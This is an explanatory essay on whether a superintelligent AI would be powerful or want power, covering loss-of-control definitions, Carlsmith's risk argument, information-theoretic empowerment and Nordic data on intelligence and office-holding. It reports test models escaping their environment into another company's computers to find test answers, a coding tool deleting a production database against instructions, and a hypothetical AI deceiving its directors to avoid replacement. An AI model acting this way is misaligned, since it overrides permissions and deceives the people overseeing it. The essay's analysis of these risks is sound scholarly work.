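# Must a superintelligence be powerful, and would it want to be? Intelligence, means and ambition in arguments about loss of control

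## What is the dispute about?

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that matter. The worry is older than the technology, and Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, who helped to found computing, both raised it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo people at every intellectual task and design still better machines. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) traces the present concern back to Good's paper.

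Some researchers hold that a sufficiently intelligent AI would seek power and obtain it, whatever its makers intended. Their critics answer that intelligence guarantees neither the ability to take power nor the wish to. They argue that a superintelligence (a system far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work) might have no way to affect anything outside its data centre, or might be able to take power but not want to. Evidence about whether an AI could take power settles little about whether it would want to, and vice versa. In their review of the arguments in *Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) therefore treat the questions separately, asking first why AI systems might seek power and then why they might get it.

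AI systems have changed a great deal during this dispute. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Many work as agents, which plan the tasks they are given and carry them out on real computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies released agents at a sharply rising rate in 2025, with more autonomy each time, and that agents differ from earlier models because they can act directly on the systems they connect to. *Loss of control* (2026), by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes one result, in which models under internal test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the computers of another company, Hugging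 Face, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test.

### The terms

Intelligence here means skill at predicting, reasoning and planning. Some writers instead define it as success in reaching one's goals. Under that definition, a dictator who always gets his way is highly intelligent, and the claim that intelligence brings power needs no evidence. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith avoids this problem in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He uses "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning, deducing and remembering, and expressly leaves out "achieving objectives".

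Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, given one's actual position. A head teacher can change the timetable, hire staff and spend the budget, but the cleverest pupil in the school cannot.

Means are the channels, resources, permissions and cooperation through which decisions take effect. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025) distinguishes "affordances", the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, from "permissions", its authorisation to use them. An employee's company credit card is an affordance, and its spending limit is a permission.

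A motive is whatever in a system makes it choose some outcomes over others, whether or not it feels anything. A self-driving car has a motive in this sense, because anyone who knows its destination can predict that it will try another street when the first is closed. 80,000 Hours uses the same example and says the argument for risk requires only this kind of behaviour.

An agent chooses actions based on their expected results and carries them out over many steps. Carlsmith's example is a person going to New York, who buys a ticket, checks the departure time and gets up early to pack. A thermostat is not an agent, and neither is a program that writes a business plan on request without choosing the words to further some objective. Being an agent also doesn't give a system the means to achieve its objectives. On Carlsmith's definition, a system that can only answer questions may still be an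 agent.

Ambition is narrower than motive. An ambitious agent has goals it could achieve much better with much more power, and it pursues them strongly enough to accept risk or break rules. A baker who just wants the shop to cover the rent has a motive but no ambition, while one who wants a shop in every town and would bribe a planning officer to get it is ambitious.

A driver on ice has lost control when the car keeps sliding despite steering and braking. Official bodies that apply the phrase "loss of control" to AI disagree about how severe the loss must be to count.

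### Official definitions of loss of control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, has the most cautious wording. It reserves "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This definition includes cases where control could be regained, but only at extreme cost. Stix and colleagues complained that the 2025 edition, which required "no clear path to regaining control", left it unclear whether such cases counted.

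The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control much more broadly, to include the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues observe that such cases arguably occur already. An AI coding tool wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. That incident fits the European definition but falls far short of the international one, since people easily regained control. A bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 is broader still. It covers systems that behave contrary to instructions, operate beyond their intended scope, pursue unintended goals or subvert shutdown, and only the last item on its list mentions harm to humanity. California's Senate Bill 53, which is already law, includes loss of control among the "critical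 safety incidents" that developers must identify and report.

A politician, a regulator and a philosopher can all speak of loss of control and mean anything from a deleted database to human extinction. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found no common meaning, and proposed three degrees instead. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can stop it with great effort. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The boundaries are rough because the team used the same estimate of economic cost to judge both how severe a scenario was and how hard it was to interrupt. The terms are still useful. Arguments about superintelligence concern strict loss of control and the worst bounded cases.

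Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. The passive kind doesn't require the AI to have any motive. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues similarly distinguish losing control "of" AI from losing control "to" it.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control. The systems must have capabilities that could defeat human control, they must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed them somewhere that gives them, or lets them gain, the access and permissions to do harm. Propensity is another word for motive, and access and permissions are means. Capability overlaps with both intelligence and means, because the relevant capabilities include persuading people and copying oneself to new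 machines, which are ways of getting means that nobody granted.

### Four combinations of means and motive

Four imagined AIs, all equally intelligent, show why the distinction is worth the trouble.

- Neither means nor motive: an AI of superhuman mathematical skill runs on a single computer with no network connection. It returns proofs to whoever types in a question, and it has no aim that reaches past the current proof.
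- Means only: an AI controls the electricity supply of a whole country, with authority over every power station. It carries out the grid operator's instructions, has no aim beyond them, and stops when an engineer tells it to.
- Motive only: training has left an AI with the aim of running on as many computers as possible. Its engineers have sealed it off, and it can answer only yes or no to questions about chemistry.
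- Both: an AI manages a large company's data centres, bank accounts and correspondence. It aims to raise the company's market share for decades to come, more money and influence would serve that aim, and it will deceive the directors to avoid being replaced.

The fear is about the AI in the data centres. Carlsmith explains why by comparing it with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or resist the people cleaning it up, whereas a capable AI that seeks power would actively oppose the people trying to stop it. An AI that does not seek power may still do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it will not fight to keep that power when people intervene.

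The situation of any of the four AIs can change. The sealed chemistry AI is safe only while it cannot gain more means by persuading people or breaking through its restrictions, and Stix and colleagues expect that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them extra access. The electricity AI is an example of what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could get, everything it would need to cause a loss of control except a trigger. The trigger might be a malfunction or a misaligned goal, meaning one that the developers did not intend and would not want.

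### Carlsmith's argument of 2021

Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to set out the fear in explicit steps in April 2021, while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His argument concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best people at tasks that confer power today, such as scientific research, hacking, strategy or persuasion. He asked how likely such systems were to cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true, so multiplying them together gives the overall probability.

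| Premise, in plain words | Probability (2021) | Product so far | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Ability, and the capacity for a motive |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Human choices |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Motive |
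| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Motive, with some means |
| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | Means |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The value of the outcome |

The motive premises rest on the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that power helps with almost any goal, so a planner with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to want more power. Carlsmith was far from sure that developers would fail to solve this problem. He thought it plausible that strong selection against visible power-seeking during training would do much to solve it, and he gave a 60% probability that well-behaved systems would not be much harder to build. He has since written a more detailed list of the conditions that an AI's motives would have to meet.

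Carlsmith was no more confident about whether AI systems would have the means to disempower everyone. He stressed that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of that. People would have seen the damage and could recall products, pass laws or ban whole classes of system. He weighed this against competition, which rewards the least careful developer, and the chance that a system would behave well for years until resisting was to its advantage.

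These figures are out of date. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, but he did not publish new values for each premise in the report. Even in 2021 he advised readers to treat the numbers as tentative, since low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. According to 80,000 Hours, the estimates of researchers who reviewed the report ranged from 0.00002% to above 77%. Progress since then has also removed much of the doubt about the top two rows, as companies compete to sell agents that plan and act. If both rows are treated as certain and the other figures stay the same, the product is about 10%, and almost all the remaining uncertainty in the argument is about motive and means.

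### Who holds what

People who expect AI to seek power by default differ in how pessimistic they are. 80,000 Hours thinks that advanced systems with long-term goals may start to seek power unless developers take specific countermeasures. According to Bales and colleagues, a small group of pessimists, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, regards human extinction as the default outcome of advanced AI.

Others think a superintelligence might seek power but would not do so by default. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls misalignment a real risk but denies that first principles make it inevitable or even probable. He pictures a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and gives it a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, so the key question is whether it would. But his definition of powerful AI already includes internet access,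 every tool a person working online has, and enough computing power to run millions of copies. Someone who doubts that intelligence alone brings power could still agree with him.

The third position is that power comes largely from authority, trust and other people's cooperation, which clever reasoning does not automatically supply. Yann LeCun argued along these lines while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. The Decoder reported him as saying that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, and that it is wrong to equate intelligence with dominance.

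The fourth position denies that intelligence brings desires, and LeCun holds this one too. LeCun (2019) argues in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. His two denials need separate defences because the desire for power and the ability to get it can occur separately. One brilliant employee may long to run the office but never get to, while another whom everyone would follow may not want the job.

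## Can a mind be superintelligent and powerless?

Anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals may suspect that "powerless superintelligence" is a contradiction, like "penniless millionaire". In the best-known definition of this kind, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled it from many psychologists' definitions in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). If a superintelligence can be powerless even on this definition, it can also be powerless when intelligence means only skill at predicting, reasoning and planning.

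### What Legg and Hutter's definition measures

Legg and Hutter made the definition exact with a formula. It gives an agent's intelligence as a single number, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives its next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the agent's next observation and its next reward. The reward carries the goal. In a chess environment, for example, it arrives when the agent wins.
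- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap the total at 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.
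- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward stays within the cap.

In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar whenever it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. With biased coins, a good learner eventually notices the bias and changes its guess. Υ adds up an agent's expected results over every game, puzzle and world that a program can describe.

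Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the preference for simple ones. Neither difficulty matters much here, because under any reasonable weighting Υ describes how an agent would do across a great many environments, and its actual situation is only one of them.

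An agent can therefore do well in one environment and have a low Υ. Legg and Hutter's example is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which played chess superbly and could do nothing else. The reverse is also possible. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest Υ that any agent could have, although no real computer could run it. In an environment that ignores its actions, AIXI would do exactly as well as an agent acting at random, because V is the same for every agent there. Its Υ would not fall, since Υ doesn't depend on which environment the agent is in. The definition therefore allows a superintelligence to be powerless.

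Even an agent whose actions have effects can be intelligent and fail. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn, and hands over the note if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is saying yes every time, but when the player says yes to that one, the man shoots them. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

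Some definitions tie intelligence more closely to a person's real circumstances. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, whom Legg and Hutter quote, describes it as skill in getting what you want from life within your own social and cultural setting. Ben Goertzel's definition concerns complex goals in complex environments. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) contrasts this definition, which has a more practical emphasis, with Hutter's all-encompassing one. But a definition that tied intelligence completely to present success would imply, implausibly, that a chess champion loses intelligence when locked in a cell and regains it on release.

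### Three minds without means

The philosopher Galen Strawson invented the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground like plants, who think and feel but cannot act. They long for sunshine and light rain and dread dark clouds. Strawson used the story to argue against the theory that to want something is to be disposed to act to get it. According to the blog post *thought experiments on desire* (2018), the story is meant to show that a creature can have desires and aversions with no disposition to act at all. The philosopher Neil Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story succeeds as an objection to that theory.

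Philosophical behaviourists, who hold that a state of mind is nothing more than a disposition to behave in a certain way, could reject the Weather Watchers. Rowland Stout thinks behaviourism may be true, but concedes that most philosophers think it obviously false. Yet even a behaviourist can accept that a superintelligence could be powerless, because a disposition can exist without ever showing itself. A wine glass in a padded box is still fragile. Similarly, a superintelligence with no output might still be disposed to give brilliant answers if someone plugged in a screen.

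The second case is a computer that perfectly predicts tomorrow's weather, share prices and court verdicts, but is powerless because it has no screen, printer or network connection. Whether it has a high Υ depends on why it has no output. If it can choose actions well and an engineer has cut the cable, its Υ is unchanged. If it can forecast but has no procedure for choosing actions, it scores no better than any other system that does nothing. Legg and Hutter grant that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without a goal or without any wish to affect its surroundings. They set such agents aside because nobody could observe their intelligence, which would be "of no practical consequence".

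The third case comes from *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. He imagined the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking may know a great deal about cats, but he can't make an unwilling cat get in. Cegłowski argued that a new AI would be in a similar position, running on a server and having to talk to people to achieve its goals. In a second version, he replaced Hawking with Einstein, who was strong enough to grab the cat. Cegłowski argued that Einstein would have to rely on muscle and that his genius would not help.

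The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that an AI with an internet connection can trade shares, rent computers, make phone calls and employ people. If it needed to get a cat into a carrier, it could hire someone through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. People are also much easier to influence by talking than cats are, because they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning.

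This is a good answer to the suggestion that an AI needs a body to get anything done, but it doesn't show that intelligence is enough by itself, because it assumes an internet connection, money and someone willing to take the job. The example of Hawking and the cat shows that without them, great intelligence can fail to produce even a small result. It is poor evidence about an AI connected to the modern economy, because people, unlike the cat, can read, want wages and can follow an argument.

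### Does intelligence need a body?

A more radical objection is that a mind cut off from the world would not be intelligent at all. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, trace this idea to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who in 1909 described animals in terms of a loop between perceiving and acting. A later school, enactivism, holds that the human mind organises itself by interacting with its environment, and some roboticists have tried to reproduce this process in machines. Legg and Hutter lend the objection some support by observing that practically every proposed definition of intelligence concerns an individual interacting with something outside itself.

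The objection could mean that a mind must act to become intelligent, or that it must keep acting to stay intelligent. The first claim is plausible for people. Children spend years handling things and dealing with others before they can reason well, and Cegłowski used this to doubt that an AI could develop quickly. MIRI answered that a machine can learn from far more experience than one person could gather. It imagined a doctor who sees twenty patients a day for twenty years, or about 100,000 visits, and estimated that Britain's National Health Service handles that many in 3.6 hours. An AI trained on a year of the service's data would have the equivalent of some fifty thousand years of medical experience. It would learn from records of what doctors and patients did, without interacting with any patients itself.

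When a system has to act to learn, it can often practise somewhere harmless. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly by playing against itself. It made millions of moves and saw their consequences, but the moves affected only a simulated board. So even if intelligence requires interaction, it need not require power over the outside world, because a mind could explore a simulated world for years without moving any object outside it.

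The second claim is harder to defend. Some surgical patients have woken while a drug still paralysed every muscle they could have used to signal, and afterwards described what they had heard and thought. They remained intelligent while they had no means of acting. Such cases last minutes or hours, so they cannot show that a mind would stay intact in permanent isolation. A sealed-off superintelligence's knowledge of the world would certainly become out of date, but its knowledge of mathematics would not, and there is no evident reason why stored software should lose its ability to reason.

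If an engineer reconnected the system and gave it a hard problem, it could produce an excellent answer at once, so whatever made that possible must have been there while it was disconnected. An enactivist could still insist that thinking consists in engagement with an environment, and that a disconnected system has therefore stopped thinking by definition, but the dispute would then be about words.

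### Measuring power in bits

If power depends on an agent's position, it should be possible to measure that position separately from the agent's intelligence. One such measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005 in *Empowerment*. They noticed that sugar matters to a bacterium, status to a chimpanzee and money to a person because each opens up more options. Counting possible actions would not capture this, since many actions have the same result, such as turning a page with the left hand or the right.

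They therefore borrowed an idea from the theory of communication. An agent's actions are treated like signals sent down a telephone line, and its later observations like the signals received at the other end. Empowerment is the capacity of that line:

Empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions A, of H(S) − H(S|A)

Here S is what the agent observes after acting. H(S) is the uncertainty about S without knowing which action A the agent took, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning the action. The difference is how much knowing the action reduces the uncertainty about S, in bits.

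A prisoner whose cell contains a lever connected to nothing has 0 bits of empowerment, because what the prisoner sees next is the same whether or not the lever moves. If the prisoner instead has a working light switch and is equally likely to choose on or off, there is one bit of uncertainty about the lamp before the choice is known and none after, so empowerment is 1 bit. If the prisoner's actions can reliably produce k distinguishable results, the maximum comes from making all k equally likely, and empowerment is log2 k bits, so eight results give 3 bits and sixteen give 4. Salge and colleagues show that in a world without chance, empowerment is always the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

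An agent may have far more possible actions than outcomes it can bring about. An agent on a grid that can step in four directions or stand still has 3,125 possible sequences of five moves. On open ground those sequences end on only 61 different squares, so its empowerment is about 5.9 bits. Walls would reduce it further, and so does chance. If a lamp does the opposite of its switch setting one time in ten, the switch gives an agent about 0.53 bits of empowerment.

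A fool and a genius with the same controls and the same knowledge of their situation have the same empowerment, because the formula takes the maximum over all ways of choosing. Knowing more can increase empowerment. Suppose an electrician reverses a lamp's switch at random each morning, so that flipping it up turns the lamp on some days and off on others. Someone who can't tell whether the switch is reversed has 0 bits of control over the lamp on the first try, while someone who can work it out has 1 bit. If the wire is cut, both have 0 bits, however well they reason.

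Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured something similar in AI agents. Their version uses the actions an agent actually takes, so it reflects skill as well as position. In one test, an agent moving around a small grid scored very low when immovable boxes penned it into two squares. An open route raised the score, and boxes it could push raised it further. In a different grid, removing the instruction to reason step by step cut the score from 0.19 to 0.01 bits.

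The team also had agents run the administration pages of an online shop, where they first had to find a username and password on a hidden page. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid details and −0.094 for typing invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative; the estimation method produces the minus sign.) Logging in gave the model access to much more of the site without making it any more intelligent.

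Bits are still an imperfect measure of power. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person who might have any one of four goals and has three moves in which to reach it. A robot can choose between two arrangements. In the first, the person can flip any of seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals, and every route to a goal is blocked. The person has eight choices at each move, including changing nothing, so there are 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. In the second, the switches do nothing, but the person can always reach their goal, whichever it is. This arrangement allows only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that tried to maximise the person's empowerment would choose the first arrangement, even though the person could not reach any goal in it.

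The example is artificial, but the disagreement also appeared in 50,000 randomly generated situations that contained no useless controls. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ranked the situations by empowerment and by a score that rises with the chance of reaching one's goals. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Other measures of power, such as Alexander Turner's, avoid the problem by taking goals into account from the start.

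### An AI with one reader

Suppose an AI can do nothing except send one 1,000-character message to a bank's loan officer. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, it can choose among 2^5000 messages, so 5,000 bits can reach the officer's screen. We can infer almost nothing about the AI's power from that number, because the officer will only approve or refuse one loan. The message can affect the loan only through that decision, which carries at most 1 bit because it has two possible results.

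The AI's recommendation may carry less than one bit of influence. If the officer follows it nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise, the AI has 0.53 bits of influence over the loan, as with the faulty lamp. If the officer decided yesterday and won't change the decision, the AI has no influence over the loan, however persuasive its message. The message might also affect what the officer tells colleagues or does with the bank's other customers. Those effects count too, and they depend on the officer in the same way.

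An agent's influence also depends on how well it can predict its reader. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that an agent loses empowerment when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour it cannot predict accurately. A superintelligence might understand the loan officer much better than a human adviser would, and so achieve more with the same 1,000 characters. How much more depends on how predictable and open to persuasion the officer is, which we can't determine by counting possible messages.

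The measure can also understate an AI's power. Klyubin and colleagues count only effects that the agent itself perceives, so an AI that never hears back from its reader has 0 bits of empowerment even if the reader starts a war on its advice. Song and colleagues avoid this by looking at later states of the world instead of the agent's own observations. But bits don't measure stakes. A choice between war and peace is worth 1 bit, while a choice among sixteen paint colours is worth 4. Song and colleagues note that one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones, and that empowerment leaves out indirect influence over what others believe and decide. An AI that can only write to people has mostly this indirect kind of influence.

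### What changes when someone uses it

The concept of intelligence allows for a superintelligence with no power at all. Examples are AIXI in an environment that its actions cannot affect and the perfect predictor without a screen. But a superintelligence that people built might still have power, because they would presumably build it in order to use it.

Using an AI gives it some influence on the world. Its answer is useful for practical purposes only if a different answer would have led the person to act differently, and that puts its influence above 0 bits. Even an AI that may answer only yes or no has up to 1 bit of influence per answer, and someone who plans a project around twenty of its answers could end up with any of about a million different plans. If people act on its answers, a system that only answers questions has the ability to slant them toward some purpose of its own, but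 whether it ever would depends on its motives.

How much influence a superintelligence has through a text box depends on who uses it and what they are willing to do with its answers. A hobbyist who asks for hints on chess puzzles gives it almost none, but a finance ministry that adopted its draft budgets unread every year would give it a great deal.

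## Do more intelligent people and species hold more power?

People and species differ in both intelligence and power, so there is a long record of how the two are related. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, drew on this record in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026). He had defined intelligence in a conversation as the ability to achieve one's goals, and the other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world. Patel adds that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

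### Patel's argument

Patel argues that if intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people do not have the most of it, since physicists do not run the world. He suspects that height may correlate more closely with extreme power than this kind of intelligence does.

He thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because he heads a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Games such as Go and Diplomacy give a false picture of how power works because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning and leave other things out.

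Patel argues that intelligence brings power, but mostly to whole societies. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world.

He does not deny that an AI could seek power, and says that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he claims that companies are making AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at these tasks has little to do with power.

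Six months later Patel changed his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, because he thinks AI will soon automate AI research. This gives no reason to think that authority and trust matter less, but it does undermine the point about training, since such a system would be as good as the best negotiators, generals and campaign managers. Patel's description of present systems has changed less. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't edit his videos.

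### Earners, executives and politicians

Patel offers examples of powerful individuals but no data. Sweden has a lot, because for decades almost every young Swedish man had to take a military test of reasoning, verbal, spatial and technical ability. Psychologists also interviewed the men and rated qualities such as initiative, persistence and emotional stability. Researchers have since matched the scores to the men's careers. They report many results in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. About one person in six scores more than one standard deviation above average, and about one in 44 more than two.

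Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the cognitive ability scores of 59,000 men with their later wages. Ability and pay were strongly related overall. Above about €60,000 a year, however, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) reported that ability also did not explain why some top professions, which include accountancy and the judiciary, have more prestige than others. The University of Amsterdam (2023) pointed to luck and the social environment a man was born into.

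This plateau may be specific to Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, made the same comparison for more than 300,000 Finnish men and found no plateau. Average ability rose faster and faster towards the top of the pay scale, and 29% of the top 1% of earners had the highest possible score. Terviö considered whether the two countries count income differently, or whether future top earners took the test less seriously in Sweden, but could not explain the difference. Even in Finland, most of the top 1% of earners were not exceptional, and their average score was only at the 80th percentile.

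Pay is a poor guide to power, since a footballer can earn far more than a minister. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, studied 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom were chief executives at some time between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets of at least $1.3 billion) was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability. Fewer than a fifth of large-company chief executives were in the top 5%.

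The psychologists' rating was the best predictor of who became a chief executive. Cognitive ability came second and height third, so Patel's guess about height is wrong for Swedish business. On all three traits combined, the median head of a large company was in the top 5%. Yet more than a hundred times as many men in management had a better combination than he did and did not run a large company during those seven years. Adams and colleagues conclude that the right traits may be necessary for reaching the top but are not enough.

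Political office is even closer to what Patel has in mind. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, matched the military scores to Swedish election records and found that average ability rose at each step from failed council candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament 0.84. Family background explains only part of this, because elected politicians also outscored their own brothers, by a margin 70% as large as their lead over the population.

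The next table gives average scores in 2011 on the military's scale from 1 to 9, where the average man scores a little over 5. The leadership score is the psychologists' rating.

| Swedish men, by occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Local councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives (250 or more employees) | 6.7 | 6.8 |
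| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Doctors and economists outscore the politicians who govern them. The economists' leadership score is barely above that of local councillors.

*Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in Finnish local elections from 1996 to 2017. Parties choosing candidates and voters choosing among them both favoured men with higher scores on personality and cognitive tests. Leadership motivation, dutifulness and the drive to achieve mattered most. Of the cognitive tests, verbal reasoning mattered more than arithmetic, and puzzles about shapes mattered least.

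### What a modest correlation shows

A rough calculation suggests that an advantage of 0.84 standard deviations matters a great deal. Suppose the scores of members of parliament are spread as widely as everyone else's, around an average that is 0.84 higher. A man two standard deviations above average is then about five times as likely to be a member as a man with an average score, and almost thirty times as likely as a man two below average. Only about 12% of members would score that high, because there are far more men with moderately good scores. So intelligence can greatly improve a person's chances of power even if most powerful people are not brilliant.

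Luck makes the most successful people even less likely to be the most able. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a simple model of this by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu. Workers in the model differ in skill and face a series of trials, and each success makes the next more likely, as a good first job does in real life. If this effect is strong enough, the workers with the most successes are less skilled on average than those with slightly fewer. Highly skilled workers still do well, but they are rare, and they gain little from luck because they would have succeeded anyway. As a result, moderately skilled workers who had a lucky start outnumber them at the top.

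The Nordic studies don't establish whether intelligence itself wins people office. Comparing brothers removes differences between families, but the cleverer brother may also be more confident or more interested in politics. The studies also don't record who wanted power. Many doctors might make good ministers but never stand for election, so their absence from parliament doesn't show that they would have lost. The top score on the Swedish scale covers the top 4%, so the data can't be used to distinguish a very able man from a genius. Both countries are also peaceful democracies, where a ruthless strategist has fewer opportunities than in Stalin's Russia.

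### Individuals and nations

Patel relies on the economist Garett Jones, author of *Hive Mind* (2015), for the claim that intelligence matters more to societies than to individuals. Jones has estimated that a person who scores two standard deviations higher on intelligence tests earns only about 30% more, while a country whose average score is higher by the same amount has wages about 700% higher. He suggests several reasons for the gap. People with higher scores tend to save more and cooperate more readily, which also benefits their neighbours. Some valuable products also require a long series of people to do their jobs without a mistake.

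A simple example shows how much that last point could matter. Imagine a rocket that flies only if a hundred technicians each do their part correctly. About 37% of rockets fly if each technician is right 99% of the time, and about 90% fly if each is right 99.9% of the time. If only one technician improves from 99% to 99.9%, the success rate rises by less than half a percentage point, so that technician would find it hard to justify a large pay rise.

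The national figures are much weaker evidence than the Swedish ones. Those for many poor countries come from small, unrepresentative samples. Wealth also raises test scores, through better schools, food and health care, so a large part of the 700% may reflect the effect of prosperity on scores. These problems don't undermine the more modest claim that able people accomplish far more in a society full of other able people, which hardly anyone disputes.

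### Toddlers, apes and explorers

These comparisons are all between humans, who are much alike. People who expect superintelligence to be powerful usually start from a larger difference in intelligence, such as the one between humans and gorillas. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014), the gorillas' fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. By analogy, the fate of humans would depend on a machine much more intelligent than they are.

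The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans became dominant by learning from one another, rather than through individual brainpower. Useful knowledge builds up over generations until a society knows far more than any member could work out alone. Henrich gives the example of Robert Burke and William Wills, who crossed Australia in 1861 and starved on the way back beside a creek where Aboriginal people lived comfortably. The explorers ate the same fern as the locals, nardoo, but had not learned how to prepare it safely.

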